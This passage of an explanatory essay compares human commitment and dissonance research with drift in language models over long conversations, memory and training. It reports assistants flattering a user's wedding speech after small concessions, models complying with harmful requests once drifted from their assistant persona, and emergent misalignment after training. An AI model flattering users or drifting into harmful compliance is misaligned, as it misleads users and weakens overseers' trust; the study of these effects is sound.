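Commitment can also make people stick to a judgement when nobody asks them for anything more. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) had students judge the lengths of lines after hearing wrong answers from the rest of a group. Before hearing those answers, some students wrote down their own judgement on a sheet that they signed and knew they would hand in. Others wrote it on a sheet they would throw away, or on a pad that they wiped clean straight after. Students who wrote nothing followed the group's errors most often, and those who used the pad followed them less. The two groups who wrote on paper resisted most, and about equally, so commitment had its effect even when nobody else would see what they wrote.

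This kind of commitment keeps people at their original position, so it should make them harder to lead away in small steps. In the foot-in-the-door effect, people go beyond what they originally agreed to.

In low-balling, the requester gets someone to agree to an attractive offer and then reveals its drawback. Cialdini and colleagues (1978) telephoned students and invited them to take part in an experiment. When the caller said at the start that it began at seven in the morning, 31 per cent agreed. When he mentioned the time only after they had said yes, 56 per cent still agreed, and most of them turned up. Low-balling uses a single request that becomes more demanding, so these students had not yet done anything that could show them they were helpful. In a later experiment in the same series, the technique worked only when people had been free to refuse the original offer.

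Burger and Petty (1981) found that people who had agreed to a low-balled request no longer felt bound by it if someone other than the original requester revealed how demanding it was. Low-balling may therefore work by making people feel obligated to the requester, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect can occur even when a different person makes the second request.

People can also escalate their commitment to a failing plan. Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive and decide which of two company divisions should receive money for research. The students then learned how the chosen division had done over the next few years and divided another $20 million between the two. Those who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. Students gave an average of about $8 million to $10 million when the division had done well or when another executive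 had made the first decision.

The students who increased their investment may have wanted to justify their first decision, an explanation close to dissonance theory. Self-perception would explain less, because the division's failure did not change what they had chosen or why, yet only those who learned of the failure gave the extra money. Students who had not made the first choice saw the same figures and gave less, so the belief that a struggling division needed more money probably does not fully explain the increase.

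### The steps in Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the most famous example of people reaching a large act by small steps. Each participant believed he was giving another volunteer electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks began at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts with each mistake, up to 450. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to the end.

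Gilbert (1981) argued that the gradual increase in shocks helped produce obedience in Milgram's experiments. A participant who has given 150 volts has no obvious reason to stop at 165. If he stops, he has to explain to himself why the previous shock was acceptable. Each increase is also proportionally smaller than the one before. The second shock is twice as strong as the first, but the last is only about 3 per cent stronger than the shock before it.

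The argument is plausible, but Milgram's experiments can't confirm it because he never ran a version that began with a severe shock. In the version published in 1963, the shocks increased gradually while an experimenter insisted that the participant continue, so we can't tell how much the gradual increase contributed to obedience.

One version of Milgram's obedience experiment gives indirect evidence that a gradual path is not enough to lead people to stronger shocks without someone in authority urging them on. Participants chose the strength of each shock and could have moved up in the same small steps, but 38 out of 40 never went beyond 150 volts.

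Packer (2008) found that, across several versions of Milgram's experiment, more than a third of those who refused to continue did so at 150 volts, when the volunteer first demanded to be released. The step to 150 volts was no larger than the others, so these participants were responding to his demand rather than to the increase. This doesn't rule out Gilbert's explanation, because gradual steps might have kept people going at the other points, but it shows that a gradual increase doesn't prevent people from noticing when the situation has changed.

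### Good deeds as permission

In the foot-in-the-door effect, doing one good deed makes people more likely to do another. Research on moral licensing predicts the opposite, that people who have done something good feel freer to do something less good. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), students were given a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. The men who did so were then more willing to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better. Perhaps, having shown that they were not prejudiced, they worried less about how their answer would look.

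Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had people write a short story about themselves using words such as "generous" and "kind". They later offered an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for those who had used neutral words and $5.30 for those who had used words such as "selfish". If people simply acted in line with how they had just described themselves, the order should have been reversed. But the study had only 46 participants across the three groups.

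Blanken and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce findings from this work with larger samples and failed each time. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) then combined 91 studies of licensing and found an average effect of d = 0.31. The average foot-in-the-door effect is about as large, roughly d = 0.35 when converted to the same scale, but in the opposite direction. Published studies of licensing showed larger effects than unpublished ones. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for probably unpublished studies and got 0.18 by one method and −0.05 by another, so the true effect may be small or zero.

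The average foot-in-the-door effect comes from studies with the same weaknesses as those on licensing. The early experiments were small, and researchers did not register their analyses in advance. The two averages alone therefore don't justify treating licensing as doubtful and the foot-in-the-door effect as established.

### When people stay consistent

If both effects are real, psychologists need to explain when each occurs. Mullen and Monin (2016) reviewed the evidence and proposed that the effect depends on how people think about the first act. People tend to stay consistent when they connect it with their values, and tend to feel licensed when they think about what they have accomplished. A man who goes a day without meat may conclude that he cares about animals and keep avoiding meat, or he may feel he has done enough and order a steak. Mullen and Monin add that licensing is less likely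 when the second act would openly threaten an identity the person cares about.

The time since an act may also matter, because people more easily see distant events in terms of values. Conway and Peetz (2012) found that people who recalled a good deed from the past week became less willing to help, while those who recalled one from more than a year ago became more willing. But Dillard and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door effect did not depend on the time between requests, although few experimenters have waited as long as a year.

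How much the first act demands of a person may also matter. In experiments by Gneezy and colleagues (2012), people behaved better after a good deed that required a sacrifice, but not after one that required none. A sacrifice is better evidence of what a person values, an explanation close to Bem's reasoning. The result also fits Burger's finding that the foot-in-the-door effect is stronger when the first request takes more effort.

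Charities face the same question with small gestures of support, such as wearing a ribbon or liking a post. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts commitment theory, which predicts that someone who freely wears a ribbon for blood donation will be more likely to volunteer, with slacktivism, in which the gesture replaces further help. The gesture should produce commitment when people are free to refuse and have no reason for it except goodwill. Even then, experiments on blood donation have not consistently found the effect. Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) found that people gave more help after a private gesture than after a public one, which may be because a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good.

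These proposals still don't explain Freedman and Fraser's best result, in which 19 of the 25 people asked to display a small sign about safe driving later agreed to the large sign in their front yard. The small sign took almost no effort and was publicly visible, which on these accounts should have encouraged people to stop there.

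## Whether small concessions lead a model to larger ones

The assistant editing the wedding speech first advised cutting the story about the former girlfriend, later let it back in, and ended by telling the man that he had a rare gift. This looks like a foot-in-the-door effect, with each small concession making the next one easier. For that explanation to be right, four things must be true:

1. The model makes a small departure from its usual character, such as giving way over the story.
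2. The reply containing that departure stays in the context window.
3. Its presence there makes a larger departure more likely.
4. The increase comes from the model's own reply and would not have followed from the user's messages alone.

Small concessions are easy to find, and researchers can count how often larger ones follow. It is much harder to show that the earlier concession caused the later one, because chat software normally keeps both the model's reply and the user's message that prompted it in the context window. For example, a user who is fond of a story will defend it in his second message and again in his ninth. If his fondness persuades the assistant both times, the first concession may have contributed nothing to the second.

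A small concession can also lead to a larger one by changing what the user asks next. If the assistant lets the story stay, the man may ask whether it is the best part of the speech, which he probably wouldn't have asked after a firm no. If the assistant says yes, the small concession has led to a larger one, but an assistant that had conceded nothing might also have said yes to that question.

Freedman and Fraser dealt with such problems by randomly choosing which householders received the small request. With a model, researchers can also edit out the concession and rerun the rest of the conversation.

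### A two-by-two design

A suitable experiment would vary the user's messages and the model's replies separately. In half of the conversations the user escalates, hinting a little more strongly each time that he wants praise. In the other half he stays flat, asking for the same kind of small edit every time. The researcher either keeps the model's replies or replaces them all with neutral ones of the same length. Every conversation ends with the same question about the same speech, such as whether it is ready. Suppose the assistant wrongly calls the speech flawless at these rates, which are invented:

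| | Neutral replies | Model's replies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flat user | 10% | 15% |
| Escalating user | 30% | 50% |

With neutral replies, the escalating user raises the rate from 10 to 30 per cent, and no concession can have caused that. Keeping the model's replies adds another 20 points. But keeping them also adds 5 points with the flat user, to whom the model conceded nothing, so ordinary replies have some effect of their own. That leaves

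$$(50 - 30) - (15 - 10) = 15$$

points for the concessions. If this figure were close to zero, the foot-in-the-door explanation would fail, however dramatic the drift.

Neutral replies are hard to write because the user's next message may not fit them. For example, a user who says he is glad the assistant has come round makes no sense after "Acknowledged". One-sentence summaries would keep the conversation coherent, and Huang and colleagues found that later answers were usually about as good when such summaries replaced all the earlier replies. However, the summary "The assistant agreed to keep the story" still records the concession. Summaries would therefore make a useful extra condition, because larger concessions should still follow if they depend on consistency with what the model agreed to, but not if they depend on the model copying the wording of its earlier replies.

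Another way to run the test is to sample the model's third reply fifty times and continue from each version with the same user messages. Some versions will concede over the story and others won't. Everything before the third reply is identical, so only chance determines which versions concede. The model also wrote every version itself, which avoids the risk that it might recognise planted text as foreign. However, the versions that concede may also be warmer in general, and that warmth, rather than the concession, could affect the later replies.

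None of this would show whether it matters that the model itself made the concession. Testing that would also require attributing the same words to another assistant, much as Kumaran and colleagues attributed Gemma's answer to a different model.

### What moves a model along the Assistant Axis

To study drift in a model's character, researchers need to measure how far it has moved. Lu and colleagues did this from the model's internal activity. They had each model play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and answer 240 questions under each of five descriptions of the role. They averaged the model's activity over the answers that fitted the role, and did the same for answers it gave as an ordinary assistant. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant gives a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. The position of a reply is its projection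 on that direction:

$$\text{position} = \langle h, v \rangle$$

Here h is the model's average activity while it writes the reply, and v is the axis. A high value means the activity resembles that of the usual assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity away from the assistant end of the axis, the models became more likely to take on other personas, so the axis affects behaviour as well as reflecting it.

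They then had stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models moved only slightly in conversations about coding and writing, staying within the assistant's usual range. They moved a long way towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever of the three stronger models played the user.

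Accumulating concessions would make a model drift steadily over many turns, but so would a user who becomes steadily more personal. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numbers that represent their meaning and used these to predict the model's next position. The latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

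Their conclusion that the latest message matters more than where the model was before goes further than the analysis, which did not include the previous position as a predictor. Nor does the low figure for movement say much about it. Suppose the previous position has no influence at all, the latest message explains a share r of the variation in position, and the effects of successive messages have a correlation of ρ because they belong to one conversation. If everything else that affects position is random, the latest message explains this share of the variation in movement:

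$$\frac{r(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-r\rho)}$$

With r at 0.65 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 0.12, close to what Lu and colleagues found. Their figures are therefore compatible with a model that responds only to the latest message, but they don't rule out some influence from its earlier replies. That influence can also be hidden in the user's messages, since these can be reactions to what the model said. One message that Lu and colleagues list as causing drift begins "You're still hedging", which is a complaint about the model's last reply.

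Another of their tests seems closer to the step from a small concession to a larger one. They had a model answer a harmless question in one of the roles and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful (r between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model). But the instruction to play the role was still in the context window, so an instruction to be a demon, for example, could produce both an odd first answer and a harmful second one, even if the first had no effect on the second.

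### Conversations with the model's replies replaced

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran an experiment close to the flat-user half of the two-by-two design, but measured task performance instead of character. A simulated user gave the details of a task over several messages. Li and colleagues then replayed the same messages with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

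Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance (95 per cent interval 0.013 to 0.041). Shortening the conversation did not cause it, since in a subset of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when Li and colleagues repeated the word to match the length of the original reply.

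Results varied widely around the average. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involved choosing software commands and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its earlier replies, while the other four models did better. On pass-or-fail tasks, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. So a model's own turns affect what it does later when the user's messages stay fixed, but not in a consistent direction.

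Li and colleagues also studied 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the complete request at once. They replaced one of its replies at a time and let it write all the later ones again. In 63.7 per cent of the conversations, replacing at least one reply improved the result. This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because they tested several replies in each conversation and some failures might have disappeared on any second attempt. When they repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

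If early concessions set off later ones, replacing an early reply should help more than replacing a late one. Earlier replacements did tend to help slightly more (ρ = −0.14 between a reply's position and the benefit of replacing it). However, the model also rewrites more replies after an early replacement, which gives it more opportunities to recover.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) reports a related effect in one small model, Qwen3-8B. When neutral acknowledgements replaced the model's earlier replies, the internal state from which it predicted its final answer was closer to the one it reached when given the whole task at once.

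Earlier replies can affect a model even when another model wrote them. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) describes agents that work over several sessions, with one model taking over another's history partway through. Qwen3.5-4B scored about 35 percentage points higher after inheriting the history of Qwen3.5-27B, which normally outscores it by nearly 50 points. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, measures of how much it checked its work fell almost to the smaller model's level. Each model also inherited the work as the other had left it, which could explain part of the change in score. Even so, the change in checking habits suggests that earlier turns can shape later ones without any commitment by the model that continues them.

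*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) finds opposite effects in different model families and interprets them as the model staying consistent with its earlier turn.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, measured something closer to character. They copied the context at various points in real sessions between people and a coding assistant, then asked an unrelated question, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A model that says in a new chat that it has no preferences might answer "Python" partway through a session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it resembled a typical assistant's. For comparison, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure.

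In the main test, 23 models continued from the same long session, and 17 of them scored at least 0.30 points lower after it than after the filler. But Claude had written the replies in that session, so most of the models were continuing from another model's replies. Ding and colleagues say they have not tested drift from a model's own replies.

Two other findings fit poorly with the idea that small concessions led to larger ones. Over 57 sessions, the shift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. If the concessions had built on one another, it should have grown. Sessions in shuffled order, or from unrelated work, also had about the same effect, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect depends on order.

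The longest session had 2,484 user turns, so a tenth of a session can be a long time, and a model could go through many small steps before the first measurement. When Ding and colleagues looked more closely at the start of one session, some models shifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. The size of the shift is also uncertain. Averages from five scoring models disagreed even on its direction, although they agreed on which models shifted more than others. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

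In these working sessions, people wanted their programs fixed. The sessions show that context can change a model's manner without anyone pressing for it, but they do not directly test what happens after an assistant gives way to a user.

### Beliefs that change as context accumulates

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models under pressure. They questioned a model about moral dilemmas and safety before and after it either debated another model or was exposed to that model's attempts at persuasion. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated beliefs and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9 per cent. When the other model used information to persuade them, the figures were 72.7 and 27.2 per cent.

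One study measured both a model's stated beliefs and its behaviour while a persuader argued with it over several rounds. To measure behaviour, it gave the model a task in which each option implied a view. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might or might not choose a vegan restaurant. Stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation got longer. This resembles a person who first agrees with a cause and later acts on it. But each round added both an argument from the persuader and a reply from the model, so either could have changed the behaviour. Replaying the persuader's messages without the model's replies would help separate the two effects.

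Models also changed their views after only reading, without a conversation in which they could make concessions. Geng and colleagues gave them up to 80,000 words by political or historical figures and asked about issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated beliefs, GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7 per cent. Longer reading generally led to more change with conservative texts, while the change tended to come early with progressive ones. Geng's summary on AIhub, *The malleable mind* (2026), reports that the models moved towards the views they had read. The texts were only in the context window and the weights stayed the same, although the summary opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained" on conservative philosophy.

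The figures for reading are lower than most of those for debate, but the two tests used different questions, so the difference does not measure the model's own contribution. Reading and research are better to compare because they used the same political questions. In the research condition, the model searched for material itself and built up its own notes. If a model's own writing influenced it more than other text, research should have changed its views more than reading did. All six models changed their stated beliefs less after research, and GPT-5 changed only 1.7 per cent. The models may have found more balanced material, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a model's own words influence it most.

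### Staying with a failing investment

A model that has committed itself to a decision should also find it hard to abandon that decision when it turns out badly. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the task that Staw had given to business students. The model either chose which of a company's two divisions would receive $10 million or learned that a predecessor had chosen. It then saw the results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, with each figure averaged over 500 runs.

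| | Model's own choice | Predecessor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| After good results | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |
| After bad results | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |

The students in Staw's experiment gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave about half a million dollars less to a failing division it had chosen than to one chosen by a predecessor (d = −0.54). Its allocations depended far more on the division's results than on who had chosen the division.

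The difference of half a million may come from a warning rather than from responsibility. Only the model that had made the first decision was told that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which alone could make it more careful with a failing division. The 2024 benchmark *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* uses a simpler contrast. It attributes a doubtful past decision either to the model or to someone else and asks whether the model would change that decision.

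In two other experiments, o4-mini did keep investing. When two copies of the model discussed the second investment as equals, they continued with the failing division in 99.2 per cent of runs, compared with 46.2 per cent when one was in charge and the other advised. This could mean that models commit themselves in conversation, but the published figures are inconsistent. The average share for the consumer division is 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall. The conditions were almost equal in size, so the overall figure should be about 0.73.

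In the remaining experiment, the prompt described the model as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years, whose stock options depended on it, and who was going through a divorce with a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 68.95 per cent of $50 million. It had made no earlier decision in the conversation and was playing a man with strong reasons to hope that the division would recover, so the result is evidence about role play and not about the effect of the model's own past choices.

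### Licensing and return to baseline

Moral licensing in people suggests a different pattern, in which an assistant is more likely to flatter a fourth passage after being frank about three weak ones. It might also compensate for several concessions by becoming stricter.

In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) looked for both in eight small open models. The prompt described something a character had done and asked the model to choose for that character in an unrelated situation. For example, Alex receives €30 by mistake and can return all of it, half or none. If models showed licensing, a good deed in Alex's past would make an honest choice less likely.

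A good deed generally made a later good choice more likely. The gap between good and bad histories was largest in Gemma 2 9B, at 15.4 percentage points, and almost zero in the smallest model, OLMo 2 1B. Several good deeds usually had more effect than one. Ministral 8B showed something like compensation, choosing better after a bad history than after a neutral one. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a possible sign of this when the prompt combined several bad histories. Attributing the deeds to a different named person weakened their effect in four of the eight models, but the deeds still changed the choices of three.

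So these models mostly treat a character's past as a guide to what that character will do next, which is closer to consistency than to licence. But the history described someone else's conduct, and the model read it in a single prompt. Whether a model's own frank replies would make it more or less frank later is a separate question. The two-by-two design could address it by keeping or replacing replies in which the model had held firm.

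Drift may also level off, as if something were pulling the model back. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked models to write three bullet points in a formal academic tone, then pressed them over eight turns to be more conversational and add personal anecdotes. At each turn they measured the divergence D between the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens and those that GPT-4.1 gave. The divergence went up and down but did not keep growing. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

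$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

A negative b means that a large divergence tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force. They take −a/b, where the line crosses zero, as the level where the model settles. But independent rolls of a die also produce a negative b, without any restoring force. After a six, the next roll is usually lower, and after a one it is usually higher, so b is −1 and the "equilibrium" is 3.5.

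Divergence did not keep growing, which is better evidence against the idea that each concession makes further ones more likely. But GPT-4.1 had the same conversation in its context, so divergence would have stayed small if the user's pressure or the earlier replies had moved both models the same way. Divergence also measures how closely a model followed a task, which is only loosely related to its character.

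The insider-trading broker example in Lu and colleagues' study shows a model returning from drift more clearly. Qwen 3 32B had complied with the earlier harmful requests every time. After the practical questions brought it back to its usual range on the Assistant Axis, it refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, even though its earlier answers were still in the context window.

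## Whether the change lasts

If the man with the wedding speech opens a new conversation, the assistant stops telling him that he has a rare gift, whereas a friend who had spent an hour praising the speech might still admire it the next day. This difference between models and people is not absolute. People may need to remember an act for it to keep affecting them, and a model's drift can outlast a conversation if software saves some of the text or a developer trains on it.

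### Choices that patients could not recall

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested whether people's attitudes can change because of an act they have forgotten. They used the 1956 free-choice method to compare 12 patients with amnesia, who lose new information soon after being distracted, with 12 people of similar age. After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before.

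Each participant ranked 15 art prints. The experimenter later laid out two pairs, the prints ranked 4th and 10th and those ranked 6th and 12th, and asked the participant which pair they would prefer to hang at home. The participant then named foreign cities as a distraction and ranked the prints again.

Lieberman and colleagues measured the change by adding the number of places the chosen prints had risen and the number the rejected prints had fallen. This total, called the spread, was 2.33 for the patients and 1.98 for the healthy participants. It was close to zero for a second set of prints that involved no choice. Participants then tried to say which prints they had chosen. Among the prints they correctly recognised from the choice, the healthy participants correctly identified 91 per cent as chosen or rejected. The patients correctly identified 44 per cent, no better than guessing.

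So the patients' preferences seemed to have changed although they could not recall the choice. Lieberman and colleagues point out that the change could have happened during the choice, while even the patients still had it in mind. In a second experiment, half of 32 students counted tones while choosing and re-ranking. Counting roughly halved their ability to recognise the prints from the choice, but the spread was almost the same with counting (1.35) as without it (1.32).

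If these results are right, people store the new attitude separately from the memory of the act that produced it. A model cannot do this during a conversation because its weights are fixed.

### What a choice reveals

In 2010, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that the free-choice method can show a spread even in people whose preferences have not changed. Suppose a woman gives two prints the same rating but really likes one of them a point more, and she chooses that one 80 per cent of the time. (These numbers are invented.) On average, her true liking for the chosen print exceeds her liking for the rejected one by

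$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$$

If her second ratings are accurate on average, they will favour the chosen print by 0.6 points, although her first ratings were equal and her taste has not changed. Her choice shows which way her first ratings were off.

This calculation gives the same answer if she chooses after the second ranking, so Chen and Risen had some people choose after the first ranking and others after the second. In their first experiment, with 80 people, the spread was 2.20 for those who chose after the first ranking and 1.75 for those who chose after the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, with 100 people who knew they would receive the print they chose, the spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, a difference just short of significance. Chen and Risen compare the people who chose after the second ranking to amnesiacs, since both re-ranked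 the prints with no memory of a choice. The spread in Lieberman's patients could also have appeared without the choice changing their preferences.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof was wrong, although the result holds in a particular case. The experiments don't depend on the proof, however, and they did show a spread in people who had not yet chosen.

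Choosing does seem to have some effect of its own. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had avoided the problem and found an average effect of d = 0.40. But this does not show that the effect survives forgetting, which was the surprising finding of the amnesia study.

*Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) tested this with the better control. The study included 12 patients with memory loss and moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, along with matched healthy people. Everyone rated holiday destinations twice, choosing one destination from some pairs before the second rating and from other pairs after it. In both groups, choosing before the second rating increased the spread between the chosen and rejected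 destinations only for pairs where people later remembered their choice.

The result has weaknesses. The patients identified 26.8 per cent of their choices correctly, and guessing would have given 25 per cent, so many "remembered" choices must have been lucky guesses. But a stricter analysis that also considered whether patients felt they remembered gave the same result. Experimenters also can't randomly assign which choices people remember. People may remember the choices they cared about most, and those may also be the ones that affect them most.

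Chammat and colleagues think the change happens when people rate the items again and recall what they chose. They consider this account closer to self-perception than to Festinger's dissonance theory. Brain activity in 20 healthy people fitted the account. During the second rating, the left hippocampus was more active for items people had already chosen between, but only if they remembered the choice. If Chammat and colleagues are right, people resemble a chat model more than the amnesia study suggested, because in both the effect depends on a record of the act.

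### Weeks and years later

Most people remember what they did last week, so a change in attitude could last even if it depends on memory. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, followed 106 students in Stockholm who had written in favour of cutting a student's financial aid by 20 per cent for each failed exam. On a scale from 0 to 7, average support was 0.58 about nine days before the essay, 1.33 straight after it and 1.25 about six days later. Forty-one students became more favourable, 59 stayed the same and six became less favourable.

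The size of the effect is uncertain because the Stockholm study had no comparison group of students who wrote about something else. In the 39-laboratory replication, even students who wrote a neutral essay moved up the scale. The Stockholm researchers had also excluded anyone who supported the policy at the start, so the remaining scores were more likely to rise than fall on a second measurement. Whatever the cause, the increase in support had hardly faded after a week, though the students may have remembered their last answer and repeated it.

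An older experiment tested whether behaviour changes too. In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Freedman describes telling children not to play with a very desirable toy, with either a strong or a mild threat. Several weeks later, the children who had obeyed got another chance to play with it, this time without a threat. According to the textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior*, children given a mild threat came to like the toy less than they had at first, and such changes were still present weeks later. A strong threat is reason enough to leave a toy alone, but children who had obeyed a mild one had less to explain their obedience, so they may have concluded that the toy wasn't much fun.

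The evidence is less consistent on how long the effects of a choice last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one study in which people's ratings of books they had chosen or rejected stayed apart for 30 minutes. In another study, about jobs, people seemed to regret their choice after four minutes, favoured it after 15, and had returned to their original ratings after 90. Both studies predate Chen and Risen's criticism.

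Sharot and colleagues studied a much longer period in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*. People rated holiday destinations before choosing between them, straight afterwards, and two and a half to three years later. Participants' preferences had changed at both later points. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, this happened only when people had made the choice themselves, not when a computer had made it for them. Chammat and colleagues question the result because the control choices came years after the first rating, while the ordinary choices came soon after it.

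### When the conversation is over

A model's drift doesn't fade like this. It ends with the conversation if nothing carries over, but software often keeps something, such as facts about the user, notes an agent wrote for its next session, or a summary that replaces old turns.

When a session outgrows the context window, coding assistants summarize the earlier conversation, a step called compaction. Ding and colleagues' collection of coding sessions included 169 compactions. On the whole, compaction neither reliably removed the drift nor made it worse. In the session they studied most closely, the model's answers after five compactions still resembled a typical assistant's less than they did after filler.

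The summaries may have kept enough of the session's tone to affect the model. Alternatively, new work may have soon recreated the drift, which seems possible because sessions of unrelated work had about the same effect. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving the model only the summary, once as written and once reworded in a flat style.

The drift was easy to undo. Ding and colleagues inserted a short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed the kind of answer they wanted, and nearly all the models they measured returned to their usual manner. Placebo exchanges suggested that the reminder of identity might not be what made the exchange work. Almost any interruption may help, much as practical questions brought back the broker's usual persona.

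### Memories and notes

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes memory systems that extract facts from conversations, store them, and put relevant ones back into the context window later. After the wedding speech, such a system might store "prefers enthusiastic feedback". When the man asks about a job application a month later, the assistant could gush from its first reply. The effect still comes from text in the context window, but that text comes from an earlier conversation.

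Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents' memories of a user's traits influence them in tasks where those traits are irrelevant. To take an invented example, an agent that remembers that a user likes cheap flights might choose an inadequate backup plan for his employer's records. In 105 scenarios, they examined the settings that agents passed to other software. With memories of traits such as cost-consciousness or impatience, the eight models chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem.

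Stored memories also affect how models reason about questions with no verifiable answer. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that cues about a user's personality changed the written reasoning by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model. The results come from single replies, so they don't show whether the effect grows over many sessions.

Both studies used memories about the user, so they show that stored text can carry a change from one conversation to the next, but not that a model's own past behaviour can. To test that, researchers would need to store a record of something the assistant had done, such as praising the speech, and compare its effect with that of a record attributing the same praise to a different assistant.

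Notes can also change as software rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that repeated summarising can exaggerate a preference. "Prefers an aisle seat if there is one" might become "prefers an aisle seat" and then "insists on an aisle seat". An agent can also save a clumsy workaround as its standard method, or move away from its original instructions as biases build up in its memory. The review explains how these problems could arise but does not measure how often they do.

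Repeated summarising could also remove the reason for an act. If a qualification has a 0.9 probability of surviving each summary, its probability of surviving ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Suppose the assistant praised the speech because the man insisted, but only the praise remains in the summary. A model that reads it then has no external justification for the praise. If models discount behaviour that someone asked for, as people seem to, past flattery should influence them more once the request is missing from the record. Researchers could test this with two versions of a summary that differ only in whether they include the request.

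### Training as the lasting kind of change

Training a model on its past output is a closer counterpart to lasting attitude change in people. If a developer trains it on the transcript of the wedding speech and thousands like it, its weights change, and it may flatter the next user even with no earlier flattery in its context window. Lieberman and colleagues thought their patients were similar, in that their attitudes had changed but they could not remember the behavior that changed them.

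The change can also extend well beyond the behaviour in the training examples, as it did in the model that learned to write insecure code and became hostile to humans. Betley and colleagues (2025) called this emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced a milder-looking version by training a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. That model also became more likely to give harmful answers on other subjects. Training on answers that expressed popular tastes did not have this effect.

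Experiments that train language models usually use many examples written by someone else, whereas a student in a dissonance experiment writes a single essay. A closer comparison would have a model write essays about a policy, some freely and some under orders, then train one copy of the model on each set and ask each copy its opinion in a new conversation. If orders work as they do in dissonance theory, the copy trained on the ordered essays should change its opinion less.

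### Instructions that limit what a model learns

Tan and colleagues tested something similar, called inoculation prompting, on other kinds of behaviour. During training, they add an instruction that asks for or describes the unwanted trait, then leave it out when the model is in use. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way normally picks up both habits. When the training examples began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

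In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When the examples carried no added instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When the Spanish examples carried an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

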